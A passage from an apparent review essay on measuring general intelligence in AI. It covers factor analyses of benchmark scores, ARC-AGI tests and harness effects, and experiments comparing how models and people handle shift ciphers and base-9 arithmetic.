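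Smaller values of p penalize low scores more heavily. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean would also be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number and reports 16, but that result depends on the number he chose. A number a hundred times smaller would have produced about 10.

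His final measure averages the scores for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent. He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, not 57, but this makes little difference. He points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support for his measure, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to agree.

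Both ways of combining the scores have merit. An assistant that forgets every client overnight would be a poor employee, and an average of 57 doesn't reflect that. But the strict measures depend heavily on one grade. If GPT-5's memory storage alone rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. The strict measures also give odd results for people. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still had an above-average IQ. A geometric mean that included memory storage would put his general intelligence at zero.

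### Missing abilities or a borrowed list

Even if nobody agrees on a total score, human tests may still show what a system lacks. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the mismatches between people and models are themselves diagnostic, and their analysis of the errors supports this. Pointing at empty space and reopening an empty box both lower the same score, but an engineer would fix the first by improving vision and the second by improving how the model keeps track of a task. The AGI Score likewise replaces a vague complaint about forgetful chatbots with a list of tasks that a developer can try to get a model to pass.

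Sühr and colleagues object that such a list describes people. Psychologists derived it from differences between humans, who have similar bodies and social lives, and the traits worth measuring in a machine may be different. Some of the AGI Score's points do seem to reflect the list's human origin. A system could run a laboratory without being able to keep a musical beat or draw circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that they set out to define human-level AI, so human abilities are the obvious standard. This is a good defence of the score as a comparison with people, but not as a measure of every form general intelligence might take.

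The two views conflict most over memory. A machine that looked up last week's decisions in its own notes would lack the human ability but might do the same job. Recalling one address from a file shows little either way. A better test would be to give the system a project in which each week's work depends on lessons from earlier weeks, and compare its progress with a new employee's.

The more serious problem is that human tests skip many things nearly everyone can do, such as holding the same opinion when the answer options appear in reverse order. Jung and colleagues reversed the options and found that some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were particularly inconsistent. Evaluators can add a check once somebody has noticed a failure, as Hendrycks and colleagues did by giving 4 points for avoiding made-up facts, but human tests won't reveal failures of this kind that nobody has noticed yet.

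## Whether AI systems show a single general ability

Psychologists found g by comparing people's scores across tests. Researchers can run the same calculation on AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. They put the scores in a grid with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a single factor will account for much of the variation in scores.

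The size of the factor depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. When every pair among k benchmarks correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k of the variation. Five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.71 give (1 + 4 × 0.71) ÷ 5, or 77 per cent. Five unrelated benchmarks would still give 20 per cent, and chance correlations raise the figure in a small sample. Researchers therefore use a check called parallel analysis. They repeatedly shuffle each column of scores, which destroys any real relationship between the benchmarks, and keep a factor from the original scores only if it is larger than nearly all the factors from the shuffled data.

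### How large the factor is

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt at a factor analysis, using 29 models' scores on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, notes that this three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few models, and that scores on different tasks still had an average correlation of 0.56.

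A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024) published a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Their 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and subjects such as law and medicine. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. They had also expected to find four of the broad abilities in CHC theory, but the statistical model with those abilities failed, and only a mixture of reading and knowledge could be separated from the general factor.

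The correlations are this strong partly because of the tests. Most of them used questions from the same published collection, and none measured spatial ability. They were also long, and models don't get tired, so there was little random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Yet scores on their own picture version of Raven's Matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with models' average scores on standard benchmarks. At most ten models took both, so that figure is very uncertain. Still, a factor describes the chosen tests, and one factor may account for more of the variation in a set of mostly text questions than in a set that includes pictures.

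*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video questions, games and tasks on a computer desktop. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. Krakauer got 90 per cent from 19 models and five benchmarks: exam questions in many subjects, school word problems, competition mathematics, short programs and postgraduate science. These percentages can't show whether the factor grew or shrank between studies, because the models, benchmarks and methods all differed.

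A large general factor doesn't require capable models. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) proposed that AGI should mean the variation that AI systems' scores on different tasks have in common. By that definition, a group of models that all did badly could have AGI, as long as the models that did better on one task also did better on the others. Measuring shared variation also misses any ability that every model lacks, because a test on which every model scores zero has no variation to analyse. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI Score.

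Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability" to AGI, partly because there were no spatial tests and partly because the models might be showing achievement (knowledge and skills acquired in training) rather than the intelligence needed to solve new problems. They left that question open, although Gignac and Szodorai had concluded that the evidence favoured achievement.

### Later models are better at everything

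Scores on different tests can correlate across AI models even if no general ability links them. Suppose a developer releases four models over several years. They score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a translation test and 30, 45, 70 and 85 on a chess test. The correlation is 0.99 because the later models are better at both, even if the developer trained each skill separately and neither helped the other. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 16, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

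Many collections of benchmark scores cover models released over several years. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks in its database, but it warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

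Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time as follows:

1. For each benchmark, fit a straight line to the scores by release date.
2. Subtract the score that the line predicts from each model's actual score.
3. Calculate the correlations and the first component from what is left.

After these steps, a model counts as generally able only if it beats the trend for its date on many benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores on each benchmark. With its effect removed, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten correlations were still positive. In the translation and chess example, the same steps would leave nothing to correlate, because the translation score rises by exactly 20 points each time.

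The remaining 77 per cent is good evidence that release date is only part of the explanation. But subtracting a straight-line trend removes only steady progress. If a new training method raised every score sharply in the same month, part of that jump would remain after the subtraction and look like a general factor. Models released on the same day can also differ greatly in size.

### Size, shared data and familiar tests

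Kearns argues that the dominant factor in these studies is largely a proxy for size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were steepest up to about ten billion values. Standard methods of factor analysis do not account for a design setting like size because human test-takers have no equivalent.

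Kearns therefore built a two-stage model in which a network's size influences several underlying capabilities, and those capabilities produce the benchmark scores, with a separate error for each benchmark. The model also allows for guessing, since random answers are right about half the time when there are two options. Kearns fitted it to 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. After accounting for complexity, it fit the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method that ignores measurement error.

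This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that general ability was an illusion. A larger network may be better at everything. If so, size is a cause of general ability, and removing its effect also removes part of what researchers wanted to measure. Size also accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, based on a correlation of 0.54.

Krakauer lists other ways in which a group of models differs from a group of people. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of this text will do better on both history and medicine because the text covers both, even if the subjects have nothing else in common. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at. A company that can afford to train for all of them will raise all its scores together, so the correlations will partly reflect its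 budget. Kearns adds that companies may publish only the models that did well in private tests.

Saturated tests, by contrast, weaken the correlations between test scores. When every model gets between 95 and 97 per cent, the differences come mostly from slips and faulty questions.

Testing more models won't correct these problems unless researchers also check what the benchmarks measure. Kearns recommends two checks from psychology. Two mathematics benchmarks should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If they fail the second check, they give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Benchmarks often do poorly on this check. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a test of statistics, algebra and econometrics had a correlation of 0.86 with health knowledge but only 0.63 with elementary mathematics.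 Epoch AI found a small gap between the median correlation for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) and for those in different categories (0.68). *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that noise in the testing can be mistaken for a difference in ability. It separates the sources of the differences in more than 4,000 models' rankings.

### Whether the factor has split since late 2024

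Krakauer's title refers to the rise and fall of the general factor. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, leaving out the science benchmark.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
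| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks this happened because developers first used the same method, training larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise. A second component appears in the last period, which includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. He interprets this component as a contrast between searching deeply for an answer and recalling a wide range of facts.

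Four models are far too few to establish this. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be run on four models and four benchmarks, and no second factor passed it in any of the larger groups. Chance can also produce a first component of about 64 per cent. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component at least that large, and with four models that would happen more often. Saturation could also have weakened the correlations, since the best models were by then scoring above 90 per cent on some of these benchmarks.

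The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, has more data behind it. Krakauer argues that it must be real, because models released within six months of each other show almost no time trend. But the 92 per cent figure covers thirteen months, and he estimates that competition mathematics scores were rising by 34 points a year. Some of the fall may therefore come from comparing a long period with a short one. He also ran a statistical test that placed a change in early 2024, but he concedes that the test cannot always distinguish a change in the factor from the general upward trend.

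Krakauer sees further signs of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he removes the general factor. Seven of the ten are negative, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing the general factor produces most of this pattern by itself, because a model's remaining scores have to balance, just as a pupil can't be above their own average in every subject. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 for any set of models, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with science, and word problems with programming. However, the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, so this grouping may not last either.

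The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is a different candidate for a second dimension, though it is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they work well as agents but are relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This looks like a difference between companies' priorities, and the pattern includes Claude models from before September 2024. The evidence so far supports one large factor and perhaps a small second one, but not a split caused by reasoning models.

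### What could produce a general factor in machines

The competing explanations of human g could all apply to machines too. Models might have a single underlying capacity, as Spearman supposed people do. Different benchmarks might instead draw on many of the same small skills, such as following instructions or doing arithmetic, as in Thomson's theory. Or skills might strengthen one another during training, as in mutualism.

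In machines, a general factor could also arise because developers improve many unrelated abilities at once to meet customer demand. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world in which one ability governs everything. In a contingent world, the general factor would result from the AI industry's priorities, and a model's high score on it would be no reason to expect success at a task its developer had neglected.

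Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not a model has a single general ability, but experiments could separate the two cases. A developer could take identical copies of a model, give each one extra training in a different subject, and test all of them on every subject. Improvement in all subjects would favour a single capacity. Improvement only in closely related subjects would favour Thomson's view, and improvement only in the subject taught would favour the contingent view. Mutualism predicts that the benefits will spread and then feed back into the original skill, so the developer would have to test the copies repeatedly during training. Such experiments are much easier with machines than with children, because psychologists can't make identical copies of a child.

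Epoch AI suggests writing a benchmark for an unusual ability, keeping it out of the training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This test needs no access to the training process, but outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for it. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, although they might spend the money even if that training also improved everything else.

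## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Evaluators can guard against special training by setting tasks that a system could not have practised. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the best-known argument for doing so. Chollet argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a chosen task by giving it unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, so its score on that task does not show how well it can learn others.

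A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that could have been applied to many other tasks, but a chess program's skill may come from its programmers. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's formula starts with the skill a system reaches on each task. It weights this skill more heavily when the task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered, then divides by the system's priors (the knowledge it started with) plus its experience of the task. The average over a range of tasks is the system's intelligence for that range.

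Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 1,000. The first is more intelligent by this measure, unless she already knew a similar game.

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can apply it exactly. He therefore proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, questions the idea of measuring generalisation at all.

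### A sample puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the colours as digits. Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, smaller than most real ones, in which 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
            Input        Output
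Example 1   0 3 3 3 0    0 3 3 3 0
            0 3 0 3 0    0 3 4 3 0
            0 3 3 3 0    0 3 3 3 0
            0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0

Example 2   0 3 3 3 0    0 3 3 3 0
            0 3 0 3 0    0 3 0 3 0
            0 3 0 3 0    0 3 0 3 0
            0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0

Test        3 3 3 3 0    ?
            3 0 0 3 0
            3 3 3 3 0
            0 0 0 0 0
```

The rule seems to be that yellow fills closed shapes, so both black squares inside the test shape should turn yellow. The green shape in the first example is closed, while the one in the second is open at the bottom. The second example has two black squares that each lie between two green ones, and both stay black. This rules out the idea, which a solver might get from the first example, that any black square between two green ones turns yellow.

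The examples fit another rule equally well, in which yellow fills a closed shape only if there is exactly one square inside. That rule would leave the test grid unchanged. A third example could exclude it, but no number of examples excludes every alternative, just as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 58 under some rule. A solver therefore has to share the designer's sense of which rules are natural. Chollet built ARC on assumptions that he thought were as close as possible to innate human ones, such as that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside.

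### From still puzzles to games

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes all three versions. ARC-AGI-1 uses grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

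ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about five minutes per puzzle. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), one aim was to make brute-force search less effective. ARC Prize kept two sets of 120 puzzles unpublished for official scoring.

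ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

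ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the player took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model won 30 per cent of the games.

### What "humans score 100 per cent" means

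*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of ARC-AGI-1 in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76 per cent on the training puzzles and 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles. Yet 99 per cent of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each.

About nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. People can solve all of the test in that sense, but the average participant solved about 60 per cent.

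ARC-AGI-3 has a similar entry rule. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the game was included only if at least two of them completed every level. *VISTA* (2026) adds that they played in 90-minute sessions, with at most 30 minutes per game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it doesn't describe the average person.

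Changing the baseline can change the scores. At the launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player as the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25 per cent. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) records that ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April. In the revised launch scores, published that month, Opus 4.6 had 0.50 per cent.

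### The scores since 2025

The ARC-AGI-3 figures below all come from ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mid-2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 16% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
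| ARC-AGI-3 | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

Success on one version did not guarantee success on the next. When ARC Prize tested o3 on both sets of still puzzles, the model solved 41 to 53 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned, but almost none of ARC-AGI-2. A year later, Alberto noted in the blog post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on both sets but 7.8 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. He thought that ARC-AGI-3 could be beaten by the end of the year if the trend continued, and it was beaten in September with the harness that OpenAI favours.

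### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The two scores used slightly different reasoning settings, but the harness explains the gap. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 98.6 per cent with the other.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each action, the model loses all its reasoning except the notes it wrote in its reply. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses two OpenAI features for managing context. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can continue to use it.

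Astra's results at lower settings also suggest that memory was the main problem. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent at "none" but 17.5 per cent at "low". It may have scored higher at "none" because a model that does no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its reply, which it can still read on the next turn.

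OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark.

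He had good reason to draw that line, because some harness scores partly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3 per cent on the public games for a demonstration harness that contains as much human intelligence as possible. This objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9 per cent, because OpenAI's features contain no advice about the games.

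Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On matching harnesses, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

The 99.9 per cent score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness. That is a demanding requirement, because few people would play well if they forgot their reasoning after every move and had only their notes. But Astra achieved the higher score with memory software attached, and someone who uses the model without it should expect worse results.

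### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

Models that worked out a game's rules generally then played about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could finish a game would need much more trial and error than a person. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

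Counting actions favours a player who thinks for longer, though. A person with 30 minutes per game may find it quicker to press a key and see what happens than to work out the result first. A model can reason at length before every action without lowering its score. ARC Prize paid people $115 a session and $5 for each completed game, and it mentions no reward for using few actions. The human players might have used fewer if they had been paid to. Even so, Astra needed no more experience of a game than they did, which is the kind of efficiency the test was designed to measure.

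### What a high score leaves open

Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's relevant knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken during the game. The score doesn't account for a model's earlier training, and outsiders rarely know what that training included. A developer can therefore still improve a model's skill at ARC by training it on many similar puzzles.

ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would leave few unfamiliar puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any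 colour code.

Weaker evidence suggests the same problem with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize credited its score to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where its improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that type of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

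Astra's score is harder to explain in this way, because the private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. But TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, initially gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability as its designers hoped, such a large gain should have raised Astra's score on that index too.

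Another limit comes from the human assumptions in the puzzles. If fewer than two of the ten testers could finish a game, ARC Prize sent it back to its developer for changes, so the test contains only problems that suit human minds. A machine may fail only because it lacks our sense of what an object is. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees and cites the Duke harness, which let Opus 4.6 do well on a game without changing how it saw the grid. But success on one game, with human help, doesn't rule out perception as an obstacle on the others. Because of how the games were selected, the test also can't reveal unfamiliar problems that are easy for machines but impossible for people.

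Cost matters less to the argument than it may seem, because it depends heavily on a system's design. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while a person who attempted and finished a game earned about $18. That difference would matter to an employer, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Among Astra's runs with the standard harness, the highest-scoring was also the cheapest.

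A more serious limit is that the task is narrow. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition of intelligence tied to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (2026) adds that ARC measures learning only within a single episode, so it can't show whether a skill lasts or helps with a later task. The paper proposes a replacement that gives systems a long stream of tasks to test both.

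ARC Prize accepts much of this. It credits Astra with real progress towards generalisation but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had called its data on human players the "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. The two positions are consistent if matching people on these games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

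### Predictions that LLMs could not handle novelty

In June 2025, ARC Prize described the "complete failure" of leading models on ARC-AGI-2 and said it could "very confidently" conclude that AGI still needed new ideas. About a year later, models were solving over 90 per cent of those puzzles. Models took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1 but less than six months to beat ARC-AGI-3.

The claim has held up better for LLMs that have only been pretrained. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, these models still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, and progress came when models began to reason at length before answering. But ARC Prize's June 2025 claim was about reasoning models. Some of the later gains may have come from new ideas that companies haven't published, and some from training on similar puzzles, so the scores don't show which obstacle the models overcame.

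Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail new tests has also become hard to defend. Astra won games it had not seen before, without being told the rules. Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that the games resembled ones in its training, but they would then have to say in advance how different a game must be for a machine to fail. Otherwise, they could dismiss any success by saying that the task was not new enough.

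The first scores on a new test format are better evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks than later scores are, because developers have had little chance to train for it. The best LLMs started near zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so their record is much less impressive by that standard. Astra has not yet been tested on a new version of ARC. A high score on its first attempt would be stronger evidence of generality than 99.9 per cent on a format that had been public for five months.

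## Experiments comparing human and machine reasoning

A new test format such as ARC-AGI-3 changes the rules, the material and the layout all at once, so a failure on it is hard to explain. A controlled experiment changes one feature of a task and keeps the rest the same. If the change makes models do worse but not people, the two probably solve the task differently. If both do worse in the same way, they may have something in common, though the causes can still differ. Many of the best-known experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, so their results need checking on later models.

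### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that training LLMs to predict text should affect how they perform even tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". Probability is irrelevant here because the same steps decode any message.

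GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 per cent of the time when it was not.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher, but when given the same sentence in the rare one, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who lost their place in the alphabet would more likely have produced gibberish.

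A year later, the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. The model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

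Later studies suggest that memorisation and faulty procedure both contribute. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy held steady from the first letter of its answer to the third only when the message was in English and the shift was 3, the classic Caesar cipher. The model seems to have memorised particular words in that cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most with rare shifts and also helped weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting. The instructions may have helped with rare shifts by explaining how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. If so, some of the failures came from one missed step that a sentence of instruction can correct.

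People are also influenced by what is probable. A proofreader often reads the expected word instead of the misprint. GPT-4's cipher errors were more unusual in that it gave a whole fluent sentence in place of the correct one.

### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that models did well. For example, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, and numbered list items in a programming language from 1 instead of 0. As with the altered Fibonacci series, a system that had learned only the usual version should do much worse on the changed tasks.

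Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the columns are worth 1, 9 and 81 and there is no digit 9. To add 27 and 36:

1. Add the right-hand digits. Seven and six make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carry. Two, three and one make 6.

The answer is 64. Someone who forgot about the base would write 63. GPT-4 got the following percentages right:

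| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted for an answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Prompted to work step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Familiarity explains the table better than a failure to understand what "base 9" means. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and without worked examples GPT-4 did better in them than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to the usual base 10 but rarer. To check that GPT-4 understood the term, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes after a given one, and it answered 90 per cent of these questions correctly.

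Wu and colleagues did not conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered version too, which suggests that some of their skill carried over. The bottom row of the table supports this, because a system that could only recall decimal sums would gain little from 16 examples in base 9.

The experiment had no human participants. Wu and colleagues suspected that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were short of time, but could manage with enough time to think and revise. That is plausible, but without human scores the study compares GPT-4 with an ideal reasoner. Most adults would probably make mistakes if they had to add in base 9 in their heads, such as carrying at ten instead of nine.

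Unfamiliar number bases alone soon stopped being a reliable obstacle for language models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o1-mini solved every problem in an experiment with non-decimal bases. Other changes to familiar rules still cause errors, at least in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, with about seven billion and three billion parameters. When problems contradicted what the models had learned, the larger model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and the smaller model's from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20, but the model kept to the usual order.

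*MatheMagic* (2025) measured this kind of relapse by counting how often a wrong answer under altered rules would have been right in standard arithmetic. The count was above chance even for larger models such as Qwen 32B, and higher for weaker ones. The errors therefore follow a clear pattern in which models apply the familiar rule instead of the new one, as people do when they write last year's date in January.

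### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

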